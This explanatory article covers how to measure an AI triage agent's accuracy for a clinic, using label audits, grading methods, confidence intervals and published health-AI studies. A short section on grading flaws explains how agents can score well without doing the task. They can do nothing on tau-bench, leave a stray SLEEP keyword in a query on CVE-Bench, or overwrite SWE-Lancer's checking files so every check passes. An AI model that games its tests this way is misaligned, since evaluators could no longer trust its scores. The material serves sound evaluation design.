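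Adjudicating only the disputes misses errors that both annotators made. BIRD, one of the test sets in the audit, used double-blind annotation followed by expert review, yet Jin and Zhu found errors in more than half of the examples they checked. An adjudicator should also review a random sample of the cases on which the annotators agreed. If the clinic later changes its rule on children's fevers, it can use the recorded reasons to find every label that relied on the old rule.

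### When experts disagree for good reasons

Careful experts with clear guidelines will still disagree on some cases. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test set, includes physicians' judgements of whether a model's reply met a stated criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 such cases, and on 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. Differences in strictness between physicians explained little of this disagreement. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the overall rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

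Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where only the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. This distinction explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would remain even if the missing context were added and the ambiguity removed.

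Adding missing information to a test case, such as the patient's age or a list of medicines, may settle the dispute over the right answer, but it also makes the case easier than the message the patient sent. If real messages often lack such details, the clinic should leave them out and count either asking for them or passing the message to a nurse as the right answer.

For other disputes, the clinic has three options. One is to accept a range of answers. For a child with a mild fever, for example, it could count both flagging the message and passing it to a nurse as right. Volkov and colleagues did this for the third of ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes, and counted a model as correct if it named any of them. This makes the test more lenient, so the new scores aren't directly comparable with old ones. The clinic should decide which answers to accept before it runs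 the agent, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the agent did.

Another option is to keep the distribution of judgements. If three of five nurses call a message urgent, the label is 60% urgent, and an agent that flags it scores 0.6. Borgohain and Mariathas favour this because it separates a wrong answer from one that a minority of physicians would have given. However, it requires more than two annotators. Exactly two physicians had judged 94% of the HealthBench cases, so most disagreements were ties. Keeping the distribution also lowers the highest possible score, since an agent that sides with the majority on a three-to-two split scores only 0.6.

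Finally, the clinic can mark a case as undecidable and leave it out of the accuracy score. It should then report how many cases it left out and how much they could change the score. If the agent is right on 171 of 190 decided cases, its accuracy is 90%. Including ten undecidable cases would put its accuracy between 85.5% (171/200), if it got all ten wrong, and 90.5% (181/200), if it got all ten right.

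### The cost of keeping only unanimous cases

Some teams avoid these choices by discarding every disputed case. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (Shah, Cogill and colleagues, 2025) describes a "golden dataset" of 500 conversations built at Amazon. Two experts rated each conversation on a four-point scale for naturalness, comprehensiveness and relevance, and the team kept only conversations on which the experts agreed exactly on all three. If two experts agreed 80% of the time on each quality, and agreement on one were independent of agreement on the others, only about half of the conversations would pass.

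Keeping only the cases on which every expert agrees probably leaves very reliable labels, but those cases are easier than the original set. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on borderline ones. Keeping only their unanimous cases would remove just over a quarter of the cases about emergency referrals.

Suppose the clinic's nurses agree on 800 of 1,000 messages and an adjudicator settles the other 200. The agent is right on 760 of the agreed messages, or 95%, but on only 130 of the disputed ones, or 65%. A test set of only the unanimous cases would give an error rate of 5%, but the rate across all 1,000 messages is 11%. That set would still be useful for finding obvious faults, because a failure is hard to excuse when all the nurses agree on the answer.

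### How label errors distort a score

A few wrong labels can change a score considerably. Suppose a task has two possible answers, 5% of the labels are wrong, and the system is right 95% of the time. If the system's errors are unrelated to the label errors, the system matches the label when both are right (0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25% of cases) and when both are wrong (0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%). Its measured accuracy is therefore 90.5%, which makes it appear to make nearly twice as many errors as it does, and even a perfect system would score 95%.

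With a for the true accuracy and e for the share of wrong labels, the general formula is:

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

The formula fails if the system and the annotators tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, a system that is wrong on exactly the 5% of cases with wrong labels scores 100%.

Rare cases are much more sensitive to label errors. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages are urgent and the nurses label all 100 correctly, but also label 1% of the other 9,900 as urgent by mistake:

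| | Labelled urgent | Labelled not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Truly urgent | 100 | 0 |
| Not urgent | 99 | 9,801 |

A perfect agent flags only the 100 truly urgent messages. The test set contains 199 messages labelled urgent, 99 of them wrongly, so the agent's measured recall is 100/199, or about 50%. Its measured accuracy is 99%.

Labelling an urgent message "not urgent" is more dangerous than the opposite error. If the nurses overlook 10 of the 100 urgent messages, an agent that misses only the same 10 will show a recall of 100%. Rechecking all the messages labelled "urgent" takes fairly little work and removes most of the wrong labels among them. To find overlooked urgent messages, somebody has to reread a sample of those labelled "not urgent".

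### Audits of widely used test sets

Label errors are common in popular test sets. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten such sets, then had five crowdworkers check each label selected for review. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in ImageNet. These are minimums because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm didn't flag.

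Volkov and colleagues relabelled every photograph and put ImageNet's label error rate at about 12%, but this figure seems uncertain. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the Volkov labels with those from an earlier relabelling. The two sets of labels agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of photographs, and they implied error rates of 11.1% and 15.7%.

Wrong labels affect some models more than others. On the new ImageNet labels, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's own categories, stayed at about 91%. Some of GPT-5.4's gain came from the rule that accepts several answers. But on single-label photographs where the original label was wrong, GPT-5.4 got 46% right and EVA-02 got 36%. Similarly, Northcutt and colleagues had found that larger models reproduced systematic label errors more often than smaller ones.

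A very high score can be a warning that a model is reproducing errors in the test labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examined a popular test of how well models sort scanned documents and judged about 10.5% of the labels to be wrong. If the errors are equally common in the test portion, a perfect classifier would score about 89.5%, and a model could reach 98.8%, one published result, only by reproducing most of the wrong labels.

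Jin and Zhu found the worst labels, with errors in 263 of 498 examples from BIRD and 76 of 121 from a second test set, Spider 2.0-Snow. These counts include ambiguous questions as well as wrong answers. They then corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD examples, 48 of which needed changes, and ran 16 systems on both versions. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while another system fell from second to eleventh. Differences of a few points mean little with 100 examples, but a buyer who had relied on the original ranking could easily have chosen the wrong system.

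Labelling errors can also spread and accumulate. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) observes that labels stay fixed after publication and that later benchmarks copy them, mistakes included. The paper also describes a way to find suspect labels with little extra work when many models have answered the same questions. Stronger models should do better than weaker ones on a sound question, so if they do worse, the label may be wrong. Of the questions the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest.

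Teams that collect cases their models fail should be especially careful about labels, because a model also appears to fail when the label is wrong. Guo found 1,892 ImageNet photographs that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Among those that relabelling clearly resolved, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled photographs of a single object that no model could name, which is the kind of case somebody building a hard test would want.

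If the clinic rechecks only the messages that its agent got wrong, the agent's score can rise but not fall. Suppose the agent fails 30 of 200 cases, and a nurse rereads those 30 and decides that in 6 of them the label was wrong and the agent was right. The agent's score rises from 85% to 88%. But the other 170 may include messages where the agent and the original label were wrong in the same way, and correcting those would lower the score. The nurse should therefore also reread a random sample of the 170, without knowing which messages the agent got wrong.

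## Scoring answers and actions for accuracy

Once the clinic has labels, it needs a rule for deciding whether the agent's output matches them. Flags are simple to score, because the label is "urgent" or "not urgent" and the agent either flagged the message or didn't. But the clinic may also want the agent to write replies and book appointments, and two good replies to the same patient may have few words in common.

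### Comparing text with a label

An exact-match test counts an output as right only if it is identical to the label. A short program can run this test for categories, dates and doses, but it will mark "5mg" wrong when the label is "5 mg". The team can prevent most such mistakes by telling the system which format to use and by putting both texts in a standard form before comparing them. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cite one analysis in which unstated assumptions about format lowered measured performance by 5.3%.

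A looser test checks whether the output contains the labelled answer. It allows extra words, but it also accepts "this is not urgent" when the label is "urgent", and it accepts any output that lists every possible answer.

Word-overlap scores such as ROUGE, which developers often use for summaries, measure how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference answer, so a false text can score well. Rudd and colleagues give the example of a summary of the Apollo 11 mission that copies most of the reference's phrases but says the astronauts landed on Mars. That summary would score higher than a correct one written in different words.

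Free-text replies are easier to score well when the label is a checklist of what a reply must and must not contain. Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The reply must warn about bleeding, advise against taking ibuprofen without a clinician's approval and explain how to reach the pharmacy team. It must not call the combination safe. If the four items counted equally, a reply that included all three required items but added that one dose is harmless would score 75%, so a forbidden statement should fail the reply outright.

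### Checking what an agent leaves behind

A grader can check an agent's actions by inspecting the records afterwards. If a patient asks to move an appointment from Tuesday to Thursday, the correct final state has one appointment on Thursday, none on Tuesday and no change to anybody else's. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the label include every final state that a successful agent could produce, such as an appointment in either of two free slots on Thursday. The check should also cover records that the agent should not change, and the required change should be complex enough that an agent is unlikely to make it by accident.

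Evidence that an agent tried something is weaker than evidence that it worked. CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can exploit vulnerable websites, counted one type of attack as successful if the command SLEEP appeared in the database log. Agents could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed it as a command. This inflated measured success by 32.5 percentage points.

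The environment can also change after the team has written the labels. In OSWorld, a test of agents that operate computers, 13 of 46 browser tasks broke because the websites they relied on had changed. As a result, one leading agent scored 28 points too low on those tasks. The clinic should run its tests on a frozen copy of its booking system, which also protects real appointments.

Checking only the final state of the records misses errors in what the agent said. If an agent books an appointment for Thursday at 10 but tells the patient "Thursday at 11", the records will be correct and the patient will be late. The clinic needs to check the message as well as the booking.

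### Agents that score by doing nothing

τ-bench is a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket whose terms forbid changes, and an agent passes them if it leaves the database as it was. Zhu and colleagues pointed out that an agent that returns empty responses also leaves the database as it was. Such tasks make up 38% of the airline set, so the empty agent scored 38%. An agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, had scored 35%. An agent that simply printed the whole database could reach 40%, because the grader for a few other tasks only searched the output for the right text.

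GPT-4o is now an old model, but the grading problem would affect a newer model's score too. The clinic's test would have the same fault if it included many requests that the agent should turn down and checked only that no appointment had been made, because an agent that was offline all day would pass those cases. The label should also require the agent to tell the patient why it cannot make the booking and what to do instead.

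A team can check for grading flaws with little effort by first running a few useless agents through the test, such as one that does nothing, one that flags every message and one that always gives the most common answer. If any of them scores well, the team should repair the grading or at least report that score beside the real agent's.

Agents may also be able to access the grader. In SWE-Lancer, a test of software engineering, the agent could overwrite the files that checked its work, even though they were in a password-protected archive. An agent that replaced them with checks that always pass would score 100% without completing any task. The clinic should keep its labels and grading program on a machine that the agent cannot access.

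### People and models as graders

Many replies need a judgement that no simple program can make, such as whether an explanation is clear enough for a worried parent. People can make that judgement, but not very consistently. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study of 28 people who graded programming work using the same scoring guide. Agreement between them was close to zero, and they were inconsistent even when they graded the same work again. The paper concludes that any examiner, human or AI, needs validation.

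A model grader receives the case, the system's output, the rubric and preferably the label, and returns a score. It can grade thousands of outputs overnight. To find out whether its scores can be trusted, a team has to compare them with human scores for the same outputs.

Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, describe such a comparison as part of SAFE-Triage, a framework for testing AI tools that question patients and judge how urgently they need emergency care. They tested two tools. One was a language model with written instructions, and the other combined a statistical model with fixed yes-or-no questions. The validation went as follows:

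1. Two critical care clinicians scored five practice cases and discussed their differences.
2. They separately scored both tools on 40 cases, using a scale from 1 to 6 for each of 13 qualities, such as diagnostic accuracy and clarity.
3. Where their scores differed by three points or more, which happened in 2% of ratings, they agreed on a final score. Otherwise the researchers took the average.
4. GPT-5.2 scored the same outputs with the same rubric, seven times each, and the researchers kept the median.
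5. They calculated how closely the model's scores followed the clinicians' across the 40 cases, separately for each quality and tool.
6. They repeated the grading with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from another company.

The model grader ranked the two tools in the same order as the clinicians but scored both lower. It gave the first tool an average of 4.54, compared with the clinicians' 5.75, and the second 4.24, compared with 4.63. Its scores for individual cases were much less useful. Heerschap and colleagues measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means two graders put the cases in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The average was 0.19 for each tool. They ignored minus signs when averaging, so even unrelated scores would have produced about 0.13 with 40 cases. The clinicians had also given the first tool nearly full marks for most qualities, which left little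 variation for the grader to match.

Some individual correlations were higher than the averages. For the second tool, the correlation was 0.48 for diagnostic accuracy and 0.44 for whether the tool had asked enough questions, but only 0.01 for fluency. When the grader also saw reference answers by the clinicians, its correlation for the recommended level of care rose from 0.31 to 0.73. This suggests that a model grades better when it has a label to compare with. But the same clinicians wrote the references and gave the scores, so the grader may partly have learned their personal preferences.

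Claude Sonnet 4.6 also rated the first tool higher, in 38 of the 40 cases, but its scores correlated with the clinicians' about as weakly as GPT-5.2's did. Agreement between two model graders therefore cannot replace a comparison with people. The choice of human raters matters too. Two postgraduate students rated the conversations for qualities such as clarity and trust, and their scores had almost no relationship with the clinicians'. The clinic might ask nurses whether a reply is safe and patients whether they understand it.

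### Errors that cancel out

For pass-or-fail grading, the comparison with people should show both kinds of grader error. Suppose the clinic's nurses and a model grader assess the same 200 replies:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses pass (160) | 150 | 10 |
| Nurses fail (40) | 10 | 30 |

The grader agrees with the nurses on 90% of replies and gives the agent the same score they do, 80%. The scores match only because the grader's errors cancel out: it passes ten bad replies, a quarter of all the bad ones, and fails ten good ones. If the clinic improves the agent until the nurses would pass 90% of its replies, a grader with the same error rates will report about 87%. The clinic can correct for this if it knows both error rates, but it can learn them only from human labels.

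Rechecking only the failures gives a one-sided check of a grader, just as it does of labels. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade 18 models' answers to easy questions. A second model then reviewed answers that the grader had failed and judged only 3% of them potentially correct. This suggests that few of the failures were mistakes, but the audit did not check for bad answers that had passed.

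### Testing the whole configuration

The behaviour of the system that patients will use depends on the model, its instructions, the documents and tools it can reach, its safety filters, the answer format, and how much reasoning its settings allow. When Kelly and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning effort from low to the maximum, the share of question groups on which it never made a mistake rose from 35% to 68%. A test at the maximum setting therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of a system deployed at a lower, cheaper one.

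Suppliers also replace models. Kelly and colleagues had to leave Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their results because Google had begun sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Heerschap and colleagues lost access to GPT-4o before their last set of simulations, so they used GPT-5.2 instead.

Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe a test of seven AI chatbots and search tools before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit's researchers asked questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics stated a wrong or outdated fact. The researchers separately counted answers that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline, and these made up 5.9%. This distinction is useful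 in any test because some errors do far more harm than others. About a third of Claude's voting answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

McQue (2026) covered the problem for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, the interface software developers use, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them similar.

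An election test two years earlier had raised the same issue. The testers used developer interfaces and acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots. Experts rated half of the answers inaccurate. Meta objected that its Llama 2 model was for developers and that the public would not use it to ask about elections.

Anthropic's objection doesn't show that Claude's web answers were better, and outsiders can't easily assess an internal comparison. Even if the answers were similar on average, a safeguard that acts on only a few questions could have changed the answers to those. The researchers could have avoided the argument by asking all the questions through the interface that voters use.

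The clinic should send its test messages through the same route as real ones, with the same instructions, tools and filters. It should record the date, model version and settings with each score, and repeat the test whenever the model version or settings change.

### Being right once and being right every time

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a system can handle the same message correctly one time and wrongly the next. Testing each message once gives a fair estimate of average accuracy but doesn't show whether the system fails consistently on a few messages or occasionally on many.

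Suppose two agents each have an accuracy of 90%. One always succeeds on 90 of 100 messages and always fails on the other ten. The other has a 90% chance of success each time it handles any message. If the clinic runs each message four times, the first agent will get 90% of messages right every time, and the second only about 66% (0.9⁴). Staff can look for a pattern in the ten messages the first agent fails, but the second agent's errors could occur on any message.

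Kelly and colleagues measured this with 544 questions in 136 families. Each family contains four versions of one easy task, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Every model answered each question six times. If a model is right on c of n tries, the chance that k of those tries, drawn at random, are all right is:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries from n. A model that answers a question correctly in five of six tries has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all correct is C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the chances for the four questions in a family gives the probability that all sixteen answers are correct.

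The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got all sixteen answers right for only 85.8% of families. Scoring whole families also widened small gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on whole families. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

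Requiring a model to answer a question correctly sixteen times in a row is a strict standard. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, so it would meet the standard on only 70% of questions if its errors fell at random. It met the standard on 92.4% because most of its errors were on the same few questions. The test set also included only questions that at least one model got wrong during development, so these failure rates are probably higher than those for ordinary easy questions.

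The clinic's agent will normally process each message once, so single-try accuracy is the better estimate of how many patients will get a wrong result. Consistency matters more when one task requires many correct steps, or when patients repeat a request in slightly different words.

A system can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. When Heerschap and colleagues ran each of their 40 cases 20 times, the tool with the statistical model always assigned a case the same level of urgency. The other tool gave its most common level for a case in 85% of runs on average. But in a separate test on 10,030 hospital records, the first tool matched the triage nurse's recorded level in 43% of cases, and the second in 57%.

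### How far a score can be from the truth

Suppose the agent handles 90 of 100 sampled messages correctly. Another random 100 might have produced 86 or 94, so the clinic should report a confidence interval with the score. The usual formula for a 95% interval adds and subtracts this margin:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the measured accuracy and n is the number of cases. At 90% accuracy, the margin is about 6 percentage points for 100 cases and about 2 for 1,000. If the clinic drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

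The clinic can also use the formula to decide how many cases to label. Rudd and colleagues calculate that testing a system with an expected accuracy of 80% takes about 246 cases for a margin of error of 5 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. To compare groups of patients, the clinic needs enough cases in each group.

The interval accounts only for random variation in which messages were sampled. If the labels are wrong, the grader is too lenient, or the messages all come from a quiet week in August, the true accuracy may be well outside it.

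### Small samples

The usual formula works badly for small samples and very high scores. For an agent that is right on 19 of 20 cases, it gives an interval from 85% to 105%. For an agent that is right on all 20, it gives a margin of error of zero, even though the agent could still fail on other cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that such intervals are often much too narrow in small tests. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the usual formula when samples are large.

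The Wilson interval is a better choice and needs only a little more arithmetic. With z = 1.96:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

margin = z × √(p × (1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

The centre of the Wilson interval is close to the score the agent would have if the clinic added two successes and two failures to the results. For 19 out of 20, the interval runs from 76% to 99%. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats every possible accuracy as equally likely gives almost the same range. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

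Kelly and colleagues used Wilson intervals for the same reason. Most of their models answered at least one question correctly in each of the 136 families, and the interval for that result runs from 97.3% to 100%.

### When a test finds no failures

If a system passes all n independent test cases, the clinic can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because a system with a true failure rate of f has a (1 − f)ⁿ chance of passing every case, and that chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n.

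| Cases without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agent that books 60 appointments without a mistake could still have an error rate of one in 20. To show that the error rate is below 1%, the clinic needs about 300 test cases with no failures. If one of the 300 fails, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6%.

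### Comparing two versions

When the clinic changes its agent, it should run the old and new versions on the same messages and compare the results case by case. Suppose the old version is right on 170 of 200 messages and the new one on 180:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 165 | 5 |
| Old version wrong | 15 | 15 |

Both versions were scored on the same 200 messages, so the clinic can compare them message by message. They were both right or both wrong on 180 messages, which don't help show which version is better. Of the other 20, the new version was right on 15 and the old version on 5. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time, according to McNemar's test. Calculated from these paired results, the improvement of 5 points has a margin of error of 4.3 points. If the clinic treated the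 two scores as coming from separate samples, the margin would be 6.5 points, which would leave open that the new version might be worse.

Pairing helps most when the versions fail on the same cases, as two versions of one agent usually do, and less when the systems are very different. Heerschap and colleagues also used a paired comparison on their 10,030 records and found a difference of 14.6 points, with an interval from 13.3 to 15.9. Treating the scores as separate samples would have given only a slightly wider interval, because the two tools often failed on different patients. The real difference is probably larger, because they had fitted the weaker tool's statistical model to the same records.

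### Near-duplicate cases

All of these calculations assume that the cases are independent. If the clinic writes four versions of each of 50 messages, it has 200 cases, but an agent that misunderstands one version will often misunderstand the others. The design effect estimates how much information the clinic loses:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of cases in each group, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The effective sample size is the number of cases divided by the design effect. If ρ is 0.5, groups of four have a design effect of 2.5, so the clinic's 200 cases have an effective sample size of only 80. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error grows from 4.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

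Results on near-duplicate questions can be only weakly correlated. Among the 12 best models in *Humanity's First Exam*, ρ within the families of four was only 0.09 to 0.20. The design effect was therefore between 1.27 and 1.60, so the 544 questions gave about as much information as 340 to 430 independent ones. The clinic can't assume that ρ will be as low for its own cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for related questions made the margins of error on some popular tests more than three times as wide.

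Repeated runs of the same message are also related cases. If the clinic runs 100 messages ten times each and ρ is 0.8, the design effect is 8.2, so the 1,000 results are equivalent to about 122 independent ones. The extra runs show how consistent the agent is, but labelling 22 more messages and running all 122 once would have narrowed the interval about as much.

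## Recall on red-flag cases

Accuracy counts a missed emergency as one error, the same as a misfiled prescription request. If 10 of a clinic's 1,000 messages are emergencies and its AI agent misses five, those misses lower its accuracy by only half a percentage point, but its recall on emergencies (the share it catches) falls to 50%. The clinic should therefore measure recall on emergencies and other red-flag cases separately.

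Accuracy and recall can rank systems very differently. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, gave each chatbot 112 invented psychiatric cases and asked how soon the person needed care. The four possible answers ranged from routine follow-up to immediate assessment. Fifty clinicians rated the same cases, and the table compares some of the chatbots with those ratings:

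| Chatbot | Overall accuracy | Emergencies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 86.8% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7% | 96.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.8% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 had the lowest accuracy of the 15 chatbots, mostly because it recommended care sooner than the clinicians did, but it caught every emergency. Grok-4 had the highest accuracy but missed about one emergency in seven. Each chatbot was tested on at most 29 emergencies, so even a perfect result is compatible with a true recall of 88%.

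An average error rate can hide misses on high-risk cases, even when it counts only advice that was not urgent enough. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Grok 4.1 made this error on 13.3% of 150 questions about respiratory problems, but on 22% of the 50 high-risk ones. The figures for ChatGPT-5.5 were 4.7% and 8%.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. Six models averaged 89% in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, where half of the 50 cases needed emergency care. The models generally recognised those cases and more often confused routine appointments with care at home. They would probably score lower on an ordinary inbox, where most messages are routine.

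### The cost of measuring rare misses

By the rule of three, the clinic needs about 300 emergencies without a miss to rule out a miss rate above 1%. If 1% of its messages are emergencies, it would need a random sample of about 30,000 messages to get that many. Two nurses each spending a minute on every message would need a total of 1,000 hours, almost all of it on non-emergencies, which don't affect recall.

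A good agent could still fail this test. An agent with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of catching all 300 emergencies. With a true miss rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. To accept good agents reliably, a clinic needs a test set with more emergencies and a rule that allows a few misses.

Checking a sample of the messages that the agent didn't flag takes less work, but is less informative than it seems. Suppose the agent reads 30,000 messages, 300 of them emergencies, and flags 3,000, including 285 of the emergencies. The other 15 are among the 27,000 unflagged messages, or about one in 1,800. A nurse who reads 500 of those at random will find no emergency about three times in four. From that result, the clinic could rule out only an emergency rate above 0.6% among the unflagged messages, which would be 162 missed emergencies. It could therefore conclude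 only that recall is probably at least 64%, when it is 95%.

The practical answer is to add extra emergencies to the test set, using cases found independently of the agent. A small clinic may still need years to find 300 this way, so several clinics might need to pool their cases.

The nurses probably can't use the agent's stated confidence to find the emergencies it missed. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' main test, the chatbots missed 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time. They also reported high confidence in nearly all their other answers.

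Testing a system repeatedly on the same emergency reveals less about its miss rate than testing it on new ones. The 23 misses came from 415 trials, a miss rate of 5.5%. If the trials had been independent, the 95% interval would run from about 3.7% to 8.2%. But the trials used only 28 emergencies, each shown to up to 15 chatbots, and all the misses occurred on nine of the emergencies. Weilnhammer and colleagues estimated the interval at 1.8% to 15.9% after accounting for the repetition.

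### What counts as catching an emergency

A system that sorts cases into several levels of urgency can get an emergency partly right. Strict recall counts an emergency as caught only if the system assigns it the highest level. Lenient recall also counts emergencies assigned any other level except the lowest.

*IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested three models on 200 invented fever cases, based on statistics from 1,200 real visits to Nigerian health centres. For each case, a model could recommend treating the patient at the centre, referring them to hospital the same day or referring them immediately. Half the patients needed immediate referral.

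All three models had a lenient recall of 100%, because none recommended keeping an emergency patient at the centre. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B also had a strict recall of 100%, but Llama 3.1 8B's was 23%. It downgraded the other 77 emergencies to "refer today", a delay that Gabriel and Olawuyi warn would probably be fatal for a patient with bacterial meningitis. Their earlier safety score was lenient recall, so this model would have scored 100% on it.

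Lenient counting may be reasonable for a condition that can safely wait until the evening, and *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* keeps two counts for this reason. "Hard" under-triage is advice below the minimum acceptable action, while "soft" under-triage is advice below a more cautious standard. The clinic should decide before the test how soon a nurse must see each type of emergency. It should count a message as caught only if the agent's response meets that deadline, so a stroke put in the "today" queue counts as missed.

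### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested how urgently it advised people to seek care. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), reports that in 52% of emergencies the chatbot failed to direct people to an emergency department.

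The test set used 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. Each version had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and sex, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance, for 960 responses in all. Three physicians set the right answers on a scale from A, "monitor at home", to D, "go to the emergency department", and their agreement was high (Fleiss's kappa of 0.90).

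Only two of the 30 scenarios were clear emergencies. Each had two versions and 16 variants, which produced the 64 responses behind the headline. The paper's supplement gives the misses for each scenario, along with four classic emergencies that the researchers tested later:

| Emergency | Missed |
|---|---|
| Worsening asthma attack | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood | 5 of 32 |
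| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta | 0 of 128 |

The 52% is 33 misses out of 64, and 28 of the 33 were for asthma. In every miss, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It often mentioned the warning signs in its explanations but gave more weight to reassuring details, such as the patient's ability to speak in full sentences.

The 64 responses came from variations on two scenarios, so they can't support a useful interval for the miss rate across emergencies in general. If they had been independent, the 95% interval would have run from about 40% to 63%. Adding the four classic emergencies would lower the miss rate to 17% (33 of 192) and raise recall from 48% to 83%. Neither recall figure estimates what real users experience, because that depends on how often they describe each kind of emergency, such as asthma attacks or strokes, including kinds the test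 left out.

The published peer-review file shows that one reviewer raised this problem, concerned that a major claim rested on only four emergency vignettes (two versions of each of the two scenarios). Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was small but replied that the failures were unambiguous and could harm patients. They added the classic emergencies on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main test, and noted that OpenAI might have changed the model in between.

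The reviewer then observed that the model seemed to do better on emergencies than the paper had first suggested, and argued that 960 responses were not 960 separate tests if most of the variations didn't affect the answer. The final paper includes the classic emergencies and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the failure extends to other conditions, but its abstract still leads with the 52%. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* reported misses in "over 50% of cases" without mentioning that they came from two scenarios.

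The paper's scoring was also lenient in some cases. In 12 scenarios, the physicians accepted either an emergency visit or an appointment within 24 to 48 hours, and either answer counted as correct. ChatGPT Health chose the appointment in 72.7% of its responses to those scenarios.

Another red-flag result is less likely to be an artefact of a small sample. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line. For a patient who reported suicidal thoughts and had considered a method, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none when the message also included normal test results. At the reviewer's suggestion, the researchers wrote five more scenarios about suicidal thoughts, bringing the total to seven. Each scenario had two versions, and the banner appeared at least once for only four of the 14. These scenarios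 are too few to estimate a rate, but one pair of messages is enough to show that irrelevant test results can coincide with the loss of a safeguard.

### Repeating the test in other formats

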